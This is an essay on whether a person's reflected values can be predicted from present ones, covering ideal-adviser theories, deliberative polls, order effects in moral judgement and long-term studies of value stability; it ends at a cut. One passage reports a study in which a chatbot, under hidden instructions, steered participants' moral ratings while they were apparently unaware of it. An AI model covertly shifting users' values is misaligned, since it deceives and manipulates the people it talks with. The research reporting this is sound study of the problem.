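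Narrow reflective equilibrium, which Rawls described but did not endorse, only finds principles that fit a person's initial judgements and corrects a few irregularities. Present values would predict its results well, mainly because it changes so little. Wide reflective equilibrium allows something like a conversion, which readers of Marx or Nietzsche sometimes undergo. Because it allows such large changes, its results are harder to predict, but it has a better claim to be thinking a matter through.

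### Whether one adviser could compare every life

Sobel in 1994 and Connie Rosati in 1995 argued that no single mind could do what ideal-adviser theories require. Their main argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To compare two lives fairly, an adviser must fully appreciate what each is like for the person who lives it.
2. Some lives can be fully appreciated only by someone who has lived them or has the character that goes with them.
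3. Living one such life, or having one such character, can make a person unable to appreciate another.
4. So there are lives that no single adviser can compare fairly.

Norlin (1995), in a review of Rosati's article, describes Rosati's example of a choice between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness. Unlike a choice between ice cream flavours, which leaves a person's tastes as they were, this choice determines whether she develops certain sensibilities or stifles them. An adviser able to appreciate both lives would have to change character so easily that she had no character of her own from which to prefer either. In Sobel's simpler example, a person who has had many kisses can no longer find out what another first kiss would be like.

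Sobel considered an adviser who lives each life in turn, forgets it before the next, and recovers all the memories at the end. But remembering a selfish life from a newly generous point of view may be very unlike living it, and the process might drive the adviser mad. Even a sane adviser might be so used to perfection that she would think her limited actual self better off dead. Since a person's outlook changes with age, her improved self at thirty might also give different advice from her improved self at sixty.

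The argument sets a very high standard for the adviser by requiring full appreciation. A person can rank a year among friends above a year of toothache without living through both. Norlin points out that Rosati's objections would no longer apply if "full information" meant everything that a person is capable of knowing. That definition would make the adviser workable for most ordinary choices, but it wouldn't help much with radical change, because the lives that a person is least capable of knowing about are those furthest from her own.

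crazy88 and a co-author suggest replacing the single adviser with a parliament, in which many improved versions of a person, developed along different paths, vote and trade with one another. No member would have to live every life, and members could negotiate over conflicting advice. But no member could compare its own life with all the others, and somebody would have to choose the members and the voting rules. They meant the parliament as a way for an advanced AI to estimate a person's values, for which a rough answer might be enough, whereas a definition of a person's good has to give the right answer in every case.

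Rosati also doubted that actual people would care what their advisers wanted. An adviser needs empathy to appreciate how tactless remarks hurt, but a person with no empathy may not care what such an adviser wants. Norlin treats this as an empirical question, which seems right. Many people take advice from wiser friends whose feelings they don't share, though they usually have some idea of what those friends are like.

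### Why a subjectivist would idealise

Subjectivists, who hold that a person's own attitudes make things good for her, face a more basic challenge from the philosopher David Enoch. If I use my watch to find out the time, I have a reason to keep its battery charged, because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch instead determined the correct time, I would have no such reason, since even a failing watch would be right. Enoch argues that, for subjectivists, desires are like this second watch. Subjectivists need a reason to improve people's desires before consulting them, but they have given up the obvious one, that better desires track the good more accurately.

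They could reply that improved desires give more plausible results, for instance about petrol. Enoch grants this for the sake of argument but thinks a theory needs a further rationale. Without one, its defenders have just adjusted it until it gave the answers they wanted.

Sobel answers that there are independent facts for the improved desires to get right, namely facts about what each option would be like. A careful ice-cream taster rinses her mouth between samples and varies their order to find out how each flavour tastes, without assuming that one of them is objectively the best. Someone who wants an option only because she has a false picture of it doesn't, in a sense, want that option. Sobel thinks subjectivists should care about desires for things as they really are, and that this gives them a reason to idealise without supposing that anything is good independently of desire. *Idealizing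 Still Not Off the Hook* is a rejoinder to Sobel.

Sobel's answer justifies correcting the nurse's picture of the dark room. It doesn't help her choose between her two equilibria, since in both she knows exactly what happened to the wife and the patient. It also doesn't explain why an adviser should be calm, consistent or kind, except where these traits help her see what an option is like. So the kind of idealisation with the clearest rationale is also the kind whose results are easiest to predict from present values, because it changes only people's beliefs about the options.

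### Choosing the procedure

Most ideal-adviser theories require the adviser to have more than correct beliefs, and some philosophers drawn to these theories doubt that anything could single out one procedure for supplying the rest. Facts about the world don't show that people judge better when calm than when angry, or how far a simple theory should override a strong intuition. In astronomy we can favour whichever habits of reasoning lead to true predictions, but we can't test these procedures that way if there are no truths about value apart from what the procedure delivers.

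Using whichever procedure the person herself favours may not settle the matter, because she may be as divided about procedures as she is about simulated worlds, or her answer may depend on what she read last week. She may also favour a procedure that protects her beliefs from every challenge. If we treat her opinions about procedures as infallible, we give them an authority that we deny to her other opinions. Someone who wants to be consistent but loves two things that conflict has no obvious reason to always put consistency first.

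We could use the reflection procedure that a person would favour once she had been improved, but we would first have to know how to improve her, which is what we were trying to find out. Requiring only that she approve of the procedure after going through it would not help, because people who have been thoroughly indoctrinated are grateful for it.

Full information is also a difficult standard because human brains can't hold everything relevant to a life. The nurse's fully informed self would need a vastly larger mind with concepts she could never form. Suppose that self advised her to give up all her friendships for something it could describe only as "a little like friendship, but not between people". She would want this too if she became that self, but she can't tell whether it has discovered something precious or has just turned into a different kind of creature. A snail could in principle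 also grow, step by step, into a fully informed mind, but hardly anyone would judge what is good for snails by what that mind wanted.

One way to avoid this is to idealise less. In *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, Ben-Moshe returns to Adam Smith's impartial spectator, an imagined judge of conduct that people construct from ordinary experience. People notice that those who judge them are sometimes misinformed or have a stake in the matter, and they learn to imagine a judge with neither fault. At first this judge applies the standards of one society fairly. It becomes universal when people stop restricting whose interests count.

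Smith expected manners to keep varying, so that conduct thought polite in Russia might seem barbarous at the French court. On Ben-Moshe's reading, however, a universal spectator would rule out slavery and genocide everywhere. Such a standard would be much easier to forecast than the wishes of a vast alien mind, since people already use approximate versions of it. But it is built from shared human experience, which a sufficiently radical change would also alter.

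### Insight and manipulation

When a person's final values change, she may have gained an insight or somebody may have manipulated her. A forecaster has to be able to tell these apart, because a value that someone loses under hypnosis might still survive reflection.

One plausible test for manipulation is whether the influence would have worked regardless of its content. If a speaker could have persuaded the same audience of the opposite view just as easily, the audience probably hasn't learned anything about what to value. But people come to love their home towns through a process that would have attached them equally to other towns, and few would call this manipulation. The usual complaint about the speaker is that his methods don't reliably lead to the truth, but someone who thinks there is no independent truth about values can't make that complaint.

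An influence can work through its content and still be suspect. Suppose a course contains no false statements or bad inferences, but nearly everyone who finishes it stops caring about strangers. A generous woman who hears about the course would probably call it corrupting. After taking it, she would say it had cured her of sentimentality. She can know exactly what the course does to people before she takes it, so both verdicts come from a well-informed person.

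If we trust her verdict before the change, she can veto any change she dislikes. Her present values will then predict her reflected values very well, but only because we have ruled out most of the ways in which they could differ. If we instead trust her verdict after the change, almost any value could count as a product of reflection. A compromise is to ask whether she would keep the new value after learning how she acquired it. The campaigner who wanted to impress a friend would not keep her old enthusiasm, and many victims of propaganda would not keep the values it gave them. But the graduates of the six-week course might all keep theirs, so this test rules out some values without settling every case.

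### Small steps and distant end points

Perhaps nobody needs to specify the ideal procedure in advance. A person could start with improvements she already trusts, such as a good night's sleep, fewer threats and more time to read. Her slightly improved self could then choose the next improvement, and so on. Most people would rather leave a hard question to a rested and better-informed version of themselves than answer it at once.

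*Values determined by "stopping" properties* presents the main difficulty for this defence, which is that a process can drift far from where it began even if every step is approved. The post compares reflection to a game in which each of two players gains a little by undercutting the other's number. They keep undercutting each other until both numbers have fallen almost as far as the rules allow, which leaves both players much poorer.

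The same can happen to a single person. Suppose the nurse gives comfort a weight of 0.2 and contact with the physical world a weight of 0.8. At every stage, she would approve a change of up to 0.05 in these weights, but no larger. After she approves sixteen changes of 0.05 toward comfort, comfort has a weight of 1 and contact has none. The original nurse would have rejected any change larger than 0.05 in a single step.

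As a remedy, the post proposes penalising distance from the starting point. Suppose each step of reflection seems to bring an improvement worth 1, and the total penalty after n steps is n²/10. The net gain is n − n²/10, which is 2.4 after four steps, 2.5 after five and 2.4 after six, so reflection should stop at five. With a penalty of n²/100, it should stop at fifty. The penalty makes the result more predictable, but whoever sets its size decides how much of the person's present outlook survives.

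A commenter on the post objected that distant values needn't be bad. He cares about literature, democracy and the human species, but he wouldn't mind if his descendants replaced them all with something incomprehensible, provided they were happy and suffered little. So the few values he insists on might survive a long journey. In reply to another comment, the post's author said that if a destination is good, people should be able to tell now that it is at least acceptable. Those who believe in objective moral truths can reject this, since the truth might horrify us today. Subjectivists would find it harder to reject, because they have no other standard by which the destination could be good.

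The defence by small steps works best at the start. Nearly every version of the nurse would approve of correcting false beliefs and of thinking when rested, so a forecaster can partly predict where these steps lead. As the obvious defects disappear, the remaining steps involve choices such as how to weigh comfort against contact, and the previous self's approval becomes weaker evidence that the original person has any reason to follow.

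### Predicting a range

If several procedures are equally legitimate and lead to different end points, present values can predict at most a range of end points. Suppose there are ten such procedures. All ten leave the nurse condemning cruelty for amusement, seven leave her ranking contact with the physical world above comfort, and three leave her with the opposite ranking. A forecaster can then say that her condemnation of cruelty would survive reflection. He can't say that her ranking of contact would survive, or that it has a 70 per cent chance of surviving. If he divided one of the three dissenting procedures into four slightly different variants, there would be thirteen procedures and the share would fall to 54 per cent, although nothing about the nurse had changed.

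With more research, the forecaster would learn where each procedure leads, but there would be just as many legitimate procedures. This differs from uncertainty about the weather, where one outcome will occur and we don't yet know which. There may be no fact about what the nurse would value on reflection, only about what she would value after reflecting in a particular way.

A range can still be informative. It may exclude nearly everything a mind could value, and it may be narrow for some values and wide for others. The procedures might all produce similar values, but nobody has run them, and psychologists' experiments on reflection cover only its earliest stages. Even if the nurse's range is narrow, it might lie far from her neighbour's.

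### Attachments that need no test

Some philosophers deny that a value must survive idealisation to have authority. In *Why Worry about Future Generations?* (2018), Samuel Scheffler distinguishes valuing something from believing it is valuable. The nurse may believe that thousands of friendships are as valuable as her own. But she values her own, which means she would grieve if it ended and sees reasons to look after it that she doesn't have for the others. Scheffler thinks people's reasons to care about future generations rest largely on such attachments and on a disposition to preserve what they value.

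He builds on the philosopher G. A. Cohen's defence of a bias towards existing things. Someone who cares only about the total amount of value would be indifferent between adding something worth 5 without losing anything and destroying something worth 5 to make room for something worth 10, because the total rises by 5 either way. Cohen thought every sane person has some preference for the first. On this view, the nurse has a reason to protect her friendships now, even if a vastly better-informed self would trade them for something else.

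The view allows attachments to be criticised. For Scheffler, valuing something includes believing that it is valuable, and that belief may rest on a mistake, as the desire to drink petrol does. People have also been deeply attached to unjust institutions. The philosopher Hilary Greaves objects that Scheffler shows only that future generations already matter to us, when the question was whether they should. A defender could answer that ideal-adviser theories also begin with what people happen to care about and have had trouble explaining why the altered version of a person should take precedence.

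Scheffler's conservatism is a view about reasons and doesn't predict what anyone would value after reflection. It has some bearing on later values, though, because people who are attached to a language or a landscape often teach their children to love it and set up institutions to protect it, which makes later generations more likely to value it.

A person could also keep the improved selves but treat them as advisers he may overrule. A gentle man who learned that his fully informed self would be cruel could take this as a warning about full information, or about himself, and resolve to become someone else. Some people think he should defer anyway, but their argument holds only for someone who has no firm convictions yet. They argue that if all good procedures agree, he gains by following them, and if they don't, every outcome is as good as any other, so he loses nothing. But a man who is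 already sure that cruelty is wrong could lose something he cares about by deferring to a procedure that might change his mind.

On this last view, a person partly creates her reflected values by deciding which of her possible selves to trust. Her present values influence that decision, and a forecaster who knew the nurse well might guess it correctly. But if she understood both of her equilibria and was still drawn to both, he would be predicting a decision that her present values do not settle.

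## What happens to people's moral opinions when they reflect

The evidence on reflection comes from ordinary people who thought harder than usual for anywhere from a few seconds to a long weekend. At best, this brought them slightly closer to being fully informed and reasoning without error, a condition nobody has ever observed. Their opinions often changed, but a forecaster also needs to know why they changed and whether they would have changed the same way if the session had gone slightly differently.

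### A weekend of discussion

In a deliberative poll, researchers survey a random sample of the public and give the participants balanced briefing papers. The participants then discuss the issues in moderated groups, question experts who disagree with one another, and take the same survey again.

*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes a poll called America in One Room. In September 2019, 526 registered voters gathered in Dallas for a long weekend, and all but three finished it. They rated 47 policy proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour) before and after the weekend. A control group of 844 answered much the same questions without taking part. On 26 proposals, Democrats and Republicans began on opposite sides, with at least 15 per cent of each party choosing the most extreme rating on its side.

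The parties moved closer together on 22 of those 26 proposals, and some of the shifts were large. Republican support for admitting fewer refugees fell from 65 to 34 per cent. Democratic support fell from 82 to 59 per cent for a $15 minimum wage, and from 62 to 21 per cent for a government-funded bond for every newborn child. The control group hardly changed. Participants moved left on immigration and right on the economy, so the organisers probably hadn't simply talked them into one party's politics.

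Democrats who turned against the bond and the minimum wage worried about the national debt and about imposing one wage on places with very different costs. Someone could accept these instrumental objections and still care about poor families as much as before. The shift on immigration is harder to classify. Many participants had undocumented relatives or acquaintances, and the groups talked about them. A Republican hearing such an account for the first time may have learned how a rule affects people, or he may have begun to give those people's interests more weight, and his rating of a policy doesn't distinguish between the two.

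Participants may also come to like the people they argue with. Over an America in One Room weekend, Democrats' ratings of Republicans on a "feeling thermometer" rose by 13 points, and Republicans' ratings of Democrats rose by 14. Stanford CDDRL's *New National Deliberative Poll Shows Bipartisan Support for Polarizing Issues* reports that discontent fell by 18 points, to 54 per cent, in a later America in One Room poll on democratic reform, although discussing reforms had not yet changed how the country was run.

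Information alone probably changes people's opinions much less than discussion does. Fishkin and colleagues cite earlier deliberative polls in which people who received only information changed their opinions little or not at all. This is a little awkward for ideal-adviser theories. Their defenders could reply that the facts have to be vivid as well as known, and that a neighbour's story makes them vivid in a way a briefing paper doesn't.

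In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (2024), Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues questioned the participants again ten months later. They combined the answers on the 26 polarised proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative).

| Issue area | Before | After the weekend | Ten months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |
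| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |
| Health care | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 |
| All areas | 4.14 | 3.87 | 4.05 |

Just over a quarter of the shift on immigration remained, and almost none of the shift on the economy did. Only the shift on health care, which had been small, remained nearly in full. When Fishkin and colleagues compared these changes with those in the control group, the long-term effect on policy opinions seemed to disappear.

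This doesn't show that people's opinions on the Sunday were worse than their opinions the following July. After the Sunday they went home to their usual friends and news and to a bitter election campaign, and they probably forgot much of what they had learned. Someone interested in reflected values could reasonably prefer the Sunday opinions, since an idealised person wouldn't forget the arguments. For predicting the values people will hold later, the July opinions are more relevant, because people act on the views they have at the time.

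The weekend did seem to have a lasting effect on voting. In October 2020, Joe Biden led Donald Trump by 28 points among the participants and by 4 points in the control group. The participants had been slightly more liberal from the start, but a model that allowed for their initial opinions, party and background still underestimated Biden's support among people with fairly moderate views. Fishkin and colleagues think the weekend made people more engaged. Participants followed the campaign more closely than the control group did, and were more likely to think their own opinions worth hearing. If they are right, reflection can change how people later form opinions, even when they don't keep the conclusions they reached at the time.

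### Two minutes with an argument

A deliberative poll changes many things at once, so psychologists have tried to isolate the effects of time and argument. In 2012 Joseph Paxton, Leo Ungar and Joshua Greene had people read about two consenting adult siblings who have sex, along with either a strong or a weak argument that the siblings did nothing wrong. Some readers had extra time to think before answering. The strong argument persuaded people more than the weak one did, but only when they had the extra time. This result fits the idea that reflection helps people respond to good reasons.

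Later researchers could not reproduce the result. *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (2022) reports two replications with Czech students, both larger than the original study. In one, with 347 students, neither the strength of the argument nor two minutes of thinking time made any difference. In the other, with 717 students, the stronger argument had a very small effect, which was about the same with or without the thinking time.

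In another experiment, Paxton, Ungar and Greene had people solve short puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. People who did this before judging moral dilemmas gave more utilitarian answers, meaning they were more willing to accept harm to one person for a better overall result. Attempts to replicate this finding have also had mixed results. *Replication of Experiment 1 by Paxton, Unger, and Greene (2012, Cognitive Science)* reports a correlation of only 0.08 between puzzle scores and utilitarian judgements among about 300 people who solved the puzzles first. It also reports that Paxton and his colleagues replicated their main results with a different dilemma.

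Psychologists disagree about how reflection changes people's moral opinions. *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) reports on a study in which people who thought about the reasons for their choices became more sensitive to moral norms but no more sensitive to consequences. Looking for reasons is different from solving puzzles, and a person who does it may well find a rule first. *Are good reasoners more incest-friendly?* (2014) found that American adults who scored higher on a test of reflection were more selective about what they treated as a moral matter. But they may also differ from other people in education or temperament, so this correlation doesn't show how more reflection would change other people's opinions.

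### The order of the cases

The nurse who thought about a deceived wife and a patient with dementia ended up with different principles depending on which case she considered first. Something similar happens to professional philosophers. *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012) tested them on pairs of well-known cases, including two in which a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. In Switch, you can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In Push, you can stop it by pushing a heavy man into its path.

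People who see Push first usually condemn it and then tend to condemn Switch as well. Those who see Switch first are more likely to accept it, but they still condemn Push. The order affected the philosophers' judgements about as much as other people's.

Order also seemed to affect which principles the philosophers accepted. The doctrine of double effect holds that it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good result than as a side effect of achieving it, which would explain why Push is worse than Switch. In *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (2012), Schwitzgebel reports that 62 per cent of philosophers who saw Switch first endorsed the doctrine, against 46 per cent of those who saw Push first. When the order of a second pair of cases reinforced the effect, the figures were 70 and 28 per cent. Schwitzgebel suspects that many philosophers let the order influence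 their verdicts and then chose a principle to fit.

A larger study by Schwitzgebel and Cushman, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, questioned 497 philosophers and 921 other academics and did not reproduce this effect on principles. Among the philosophers, 59 per cent endorsed the doctrine after seeing Switch first and 62 per cent after seeing it second, so the earlier figures are weak evidence.

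The effect on verdicts appeared again. On a scale from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad), respondents gave Switch an average of 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second. They gave Push and Switch the same rating 24 per cent of the time when Switch came first and 45 per cent of the time when it came second. Sampling error aside, this means that for at least 21 per cent of people, whether they judged the cases equivalent depended on the order.

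Schwitzgebel and Cushman tried to eliminate the order effect by telling half the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other versions of each case, and by making them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long over the boxcar cases as the others and were less likely to rate the two cases the same (39 per cent against 54 per cent), so reflection did change their opinions. But the order of the cases affected their answers as much as it affected the others'. The effect was no smaller among specialists in ethics, or among philosophers who said they had settled views on the problem before the experiment.

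Philosophical training may reduce some other biases, though the evidence is thin. Horvath and Wiegmann, in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, tested five ways of framing a moral choice. By a strict statistical standard, moral philosophers were affected only by whether the description mentioned lives saved or lives lost. Laypeople were also more willing to endorse diverting a shark when the question mentioned the five swimmers this would save than when it mentioned the fisherman it would kill. However, the overall difference between the groups wasn't statistically significant, and the shark result wouldn't be either after correcting for the number of tests.

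### Revising a choice or a principle

Someone whose choice breaks a principle she accepts can revise either the choice or the principle. Researchers have studied this mostly with gambles, where it is easy to prove that a choice breaks a rule. One such rule is the independence axiom. Suppose a woman prefers £3,000 for sure to an 80 per cent chance of £4,000. Now suppose she must first win a draw, with a one in four chance, to get either option. Her choice is now between a 25 per cent chance of £3,000 and a 20 per cent chance of £4,000. The axiom requires her to still prefer the £3,000, because the draw is the same whichever option she picks, but many people switch to the £4,000.

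In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave students choices in which people often violate this axiom, along with written arguments for and against obeying it. Many students still violated it after reading a clear case for it.

People seem more willing to revise a judgment to fit a principle if they have committed themselves to the principle first. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) asked participants which axioms they wanted their decisions to satisfy, then had them choose between lotteries. Participants could reconsider choices that broke an axiom they had endorsed, and many changed their choices to fit the axioms.

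Participants may have endorsed some of the axioms just because they sounded reasonable. Nielsen and Rehbeck included control rules to check for this. Sixty per cent of participants endorsed all six real axioms, but only 39 per cent endorsed all six and none of the control rules. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) also points out that such experiments involve some "education" or "preaching", and that people who keep breaking an axiom may think it rational to do so.

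Order plausibly explains part of the difference between the two experiments' results, but the experiments differ in several ways, so it may not. People who have just endorsed a rule have a reason to see a later choice that breaks it as a mistake. If they make the choice first, they have a reason to look for flaws in the rule instead. If moral reflection works the same way, whether the nurse gives up a verdict or a principle may depend on which she committed to first.

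### Defending answers they never gave

In a study published in 2012, the psychologists Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg gave 160 people in Sweden a paper questionnaire about moral principles and topical issues, such as whether governments should be allowed to monitor email to fight crime. They then used a concealed slip of paper to reverse the meaning of two statements, so that someone who had opposed monitoring now appeared to have supported it. When the experimenters went through the answers with the participants, 69 per cent of them failed to notice at least one reversal. Many gave coherent arguments for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier. The psychologists call this effect choice blindness.

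Asking the nurse for her reasons is an unreliable way to discover her values, because she may sincerely offer a reason that had nothing to do with her answer.

Choice blindness, like the inconsistent answers about bets, casts more doubt on people's particular verdicts than on their broad values. Some participants may have trusted the form more than their memory. Most people care about both privacy and safety, so they can sincerely argue either side of a question about surveillance.

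### Persuasion that lasts

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), Teng, Zhong and colleagues asked 53 people in Hong Kong, mostly students in their early twenties, to rate the immorality of eight acts from 1 to 9. In one, a manager promotes a relative who does her job badly. In another, a teacher hits a pupil's hand with a ruler for falling asleep. After each rating, the participant talked with an AI chatbot for five minutes. In four of the eight rounds, the chatbot discussed the act, with hidden instructions to raise ratings below 5 and lower ratings above 5. In the other four, it chatted about neutral topics, such as whether cats or dogs make better pets.

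Among the 26 people whose data allowed this comparison, initially low ratings rose from an average of 3.2 to 4.4 straight after the conversation and 4.7 two weeks later. Among 47 people, initially high ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.0 and then to 6.8. Ratings in the neutral rounds did not change significantly. Participants found the two kinds of chatbot equally likeable and convincing, and Teng and colleagues take this as a sign that participants were unaware of the influence. Participants' opinions about how severely to punish the wrongdoers changed much less consistently.

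The lasting part of the effect may be smaller than these figures suggest. The chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way anyway when people answer a second time, because some were extreme partly by chance. Teng and colleagues checked for this drift by separating high and low ratings in the neutral rounds. Neither had moved straight after the conversation, so drift does not seem to explain the immediate effect. Two weeks later, however, the high ratings in the neutral rounds had fallen too. The neutral chats also gave people no chance to discuss the act, so some of the immediate effect could have come from thinking about it for five minutes rather than from the chatbot's steering.

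Even if participants kept their new ratings for life, that would not make them the product of reflection. The chatbot was instructed to raise relevant considerations, such as irreversible harm when it argued for strictness and pressure on the wrongdoer when it argued for leniency. But it chose which ones to raise based on the participant's first rating. Someone who gave the manager a 4 heard why favouritism is serious, while someone who gave him a 6 heard excuses for him. A participant who learned this and then heard the opposing arguments might keep her new rating or abandon it. We can't tell which from the fact that she kept it for two weeks without knowing how the chatbot had chosen its arguments.

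How long an opinion lasts depends partly on what happens to the person afterwards. The voters in Dallas heard both sides and then lived through months of partisan campaigning. The participants in Hong Kong heard only one side, and probably nobody mentioned the manager to them again. Durability is therefore a poor test of reflection, because an opinion produced by five minutes of steering could easily outlast one formed over a weekend of balanced discussion.

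### From a weekend to a lifetime

People changed their minds most about unfamiliar proposals and borderline cases. Democrats' average support for the newborn bond fell from 6.8 to 3.5, but their opposition to repealing the Affordable Care Act, which the parties had fought over for years, did not change. Changing the order of the cases shifted verdicts on Switch by a full point, but verdicts on Push by only 0.3. Teng and colleagues chose acts that people considered moderately wrong, and did not test whether participants could be persuaded to accept something like torture. Strong opinions can change too, as Republicans' opinions on refugees did. Fishkin and colleagues suspect that many partisans had never seriously considered the other side's arguments. If they are right, an opinion may be strong only because nobody has challenged it.

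These studies are weak evidence that values change, because they mostly recorded verdicts on policies and cases. They also took place under present conditions, so participants who thought about a policy for a weekend couldn't live under it for twenty years and find out what they had overlooked.

A lifetime of reflection also differs from a long series of weekends in which people hear arguments that somebody chose for them. Over decades, people choose many of their own books and friends, and their earlier conclusions influence those choices. A woman who becomes slightly more sympathetic to refugees might volunteer at a shelter and become much more sympathetic, or she might have a bad experience there and change her mind again.

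Still, the direction in which people first move should be some evidence of where full reflection would lead them. If a weekend of balanced discussion makes people more open to immigration, it would be odd to bet that further reflection will leave them more hostile than when they began. Suppose a forecaster initially thinks full reflection is equally likely to make them more open or less. Suppose too that the shift over the first weekend matches the direction of the eventual change 70 per cent of the time, whichever direction that is. After seeing them become more open, he should put the chance that they will end up more open at 70 per cent. If the two match only 52 per cent of the time, the chance is 52 per cent. Nobody knows the true figure, because nobody has seen where full reflection leads.

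A forecaster can at least check whether the direction of a change in opinion depends on incidental details of how people were asked to reflect. For Switch it does, since people's opinion of it rises or falls with the order of the cases. The shift on immigration looks more reliable because it appeared across several proposals and in both parties, though all the participants had the same briefing papers. If opinion still moved the same way when different organisers wrote new papers and changed the order of the sessions, the direction would be better evidence of where longer reflection leads.

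Even if we reliably knew which direction reflection moves people, we wouldn't know how far they would go. The immigration score fell by 1.17 points over the weekend, from 4.34 to 3.17. The participants' answers don't show whether that was all the change reflection would produce, half of it or a third. If it was all of it, the score would end at 3.17. If it was half, and the rest continued in the same direction, the score would end at 2.0, and if it was a third, at about 0.8.

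## How stable a person's values are when circumstances change

The voters who spent a weekend in Dallas went home to the same jobs, families and neighbours. To learn how values respond to new circumstances, a forecaster needs to measure people's values before and after their lives change. Psychologists have followed thousands of people for a decade or more, through careers, marriages and moves abroad, although most of them experienced only ordinary changes.

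### Measuring values

Most of this research uses Schwartz's circle of ten values, which form four groups, each with an opposite.

| Group | Values in it | Opposite group |
|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | universalism, benevolence | Self-enhancement |
| Self-enhancement | power, achievement | Self-transcendence |
| Openness to change | self-direction, stimulation, hedonism | Conservation |
| Conservation | security, conformity, tradition | Openness to change |

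In the Schwartz Value Survey, people rate 57 terms from −1 (opposed to my values) to 7 (of supreme importance). Children and others who struggle with abstract terms can use the Portrait Value Questionnaire instead. They read descriptions of imaginary people, such as someone who wants to be very successful and hopes others will notice, and say how similar each person is to them.

Some people rate nearly every value highly, so researchers often subtract a person's average rating from each of their ratings. Someone who rates security 6 and has an average of 5 gets a score of 1 for security, as does someone who rates it 4 and has an average of 3. These scores are good for comparing priorities, but they wouldn't change if people came to care less about every value by the same amount.

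### Three kinds of stability

A value has rank-order stability if the people who now care about it more than others still do later. It has mean-level stability if its average importance in the group stays the same. A person has profile stability if she keeps her values in the same order of priority.

| | Security at 25 | Security at 45 | Stimulation at 25 | Stimulation at 45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
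| Ann | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Ben | 4 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Cara | 5 | 7 | 6 | 6 |

Of the three people, Cara rates both values highest at both ages and Ann rates them lowest, so rank-order stability is perfect. But the average security rating has risen from 4 to 6, and all three people now rate security above stimulation instead of below it. If Ann's security rating had instead risen from 3 to 5 while Cara's fell from 5 to 3, the average would have stayed at 4 and the rank order would have reversed.

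A radical change would affect nearly everyone at once, as ageing does in this example. Everyone's priorities could change completely while people kept the same rank order relative to one another on each value, so a high rank-order correlation is of little use for predicting what people will care about.

### Values over an adult life

*Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022) measured all three kinds of stability in 1,599 Dutch people aged 16 to 84 in 2008, who answered seven surveys by 2020. The surveys covered nine of the ten values. On average, a person's order of priorities in 2008 correlated with their order in 2020 at 0.61, where 1 would mean no change and 0 would mean no relationship between the two orders. The correlation was 0.64 for Baby Boomers and 0.48 for Millennials. The rank order between people was less stable, with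 an average correlation of 0.44.

Much of that instability appeared within a year. The average rank-order correlation between 2008 and 2009 was only 0.53, though people's values had presumably not changed much. If we assume that noise in the answers explains why the one-year correlation was below 1, and that the surveys were equally noisy each time, the correlation between people's underlying values twelve years apart would be about 0.44/0.53, or 0.83. That estimate is probably too high, because some people must have changed during the first year, but it suggests that values are more stable than the raw correlations indicate.

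Average levels changed most among the Millennials, who came to care more about benevolence, universalism, self-direction and security, and less about stimulation and power. However, the sample included only 106 Millennials, and the surveys measured stimulation and power with one question each. No generation changed significantly in hedonism, achievement or conformity, although hedonism mattered more to each younger generation. A prediction in 2008 that young Dutch people would soon lose interest in pleasure, because older people cared less about it, would have been wrong for at least twelve years.

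Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues followed Germans for longer in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (2023). The 242 participants were peace activists and sympathisers, most of them highly educated, who were about 28 years old in 1999 and 46 in 2017. On a nine-point scale, the average importance of conservation rose from 4.67 to 5.16 and self-transcendence rose from 6.19 to 6.41, while self-enhancement fell by 0.2. Openness to change dipped in their thirties and then recovered. Rank-order correlations between consecutive surveys, three and a half years apart, ranged from 0.48 to 0.69.

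A little over 40 per cent of the variation in the activists' ratings came from individuals giving different answers at different times. Steady individual trends accounted for only about 3 to 6 per cent. The rest of the change within individuals was some mixture of error, passing moods and changes that followed no steady trend.

Smallenbroek and colleagues also analysed answers from 7,833 people in a representative German survey, whose average age rose from 21 in 1990 to about 45 in 2016. Conservation and self-transcendence again became more important and self-enhancement less so, mostly between people's mid-twenties and mid-thirties. But the survey did not use Schwartz's questions, and its measure of conservation combined the importance of a happy partnership with that of having children. The rise in conservation of almost 0.4 points on a four-point scale may therefore reflect little more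 than the importance of family to people who were starting one. Most respondents took part for only some of the 26 years.

Researchers disagree about how much of the difference between young and old people's values comes from ageing. Leijen and colleagues attribute most of it to generation. Smallenbroek and Stanciu, who used the same Dutch panel, found few differences between generations and found that individuals' values kept changing until late adulthood. One possible reason for the disagreement is that Leijen and colleagues kept only people who had answered every survey, about a quarter of the original sample. Even for forecasts about ordinary life, the best guide to what today's twenty-year-olds will value at sixty is what they value now if generation matters most, but what today's sixty-year-olds value if ageing does.

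### Settled dispositions and lasting updates

When someone changes her answer to a question, she may have changed her mind for good or she may drift back to her old answer. In *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, Kiley and Vaisey (2020) devised a test that needs three interviews with the same person to tell these apart.

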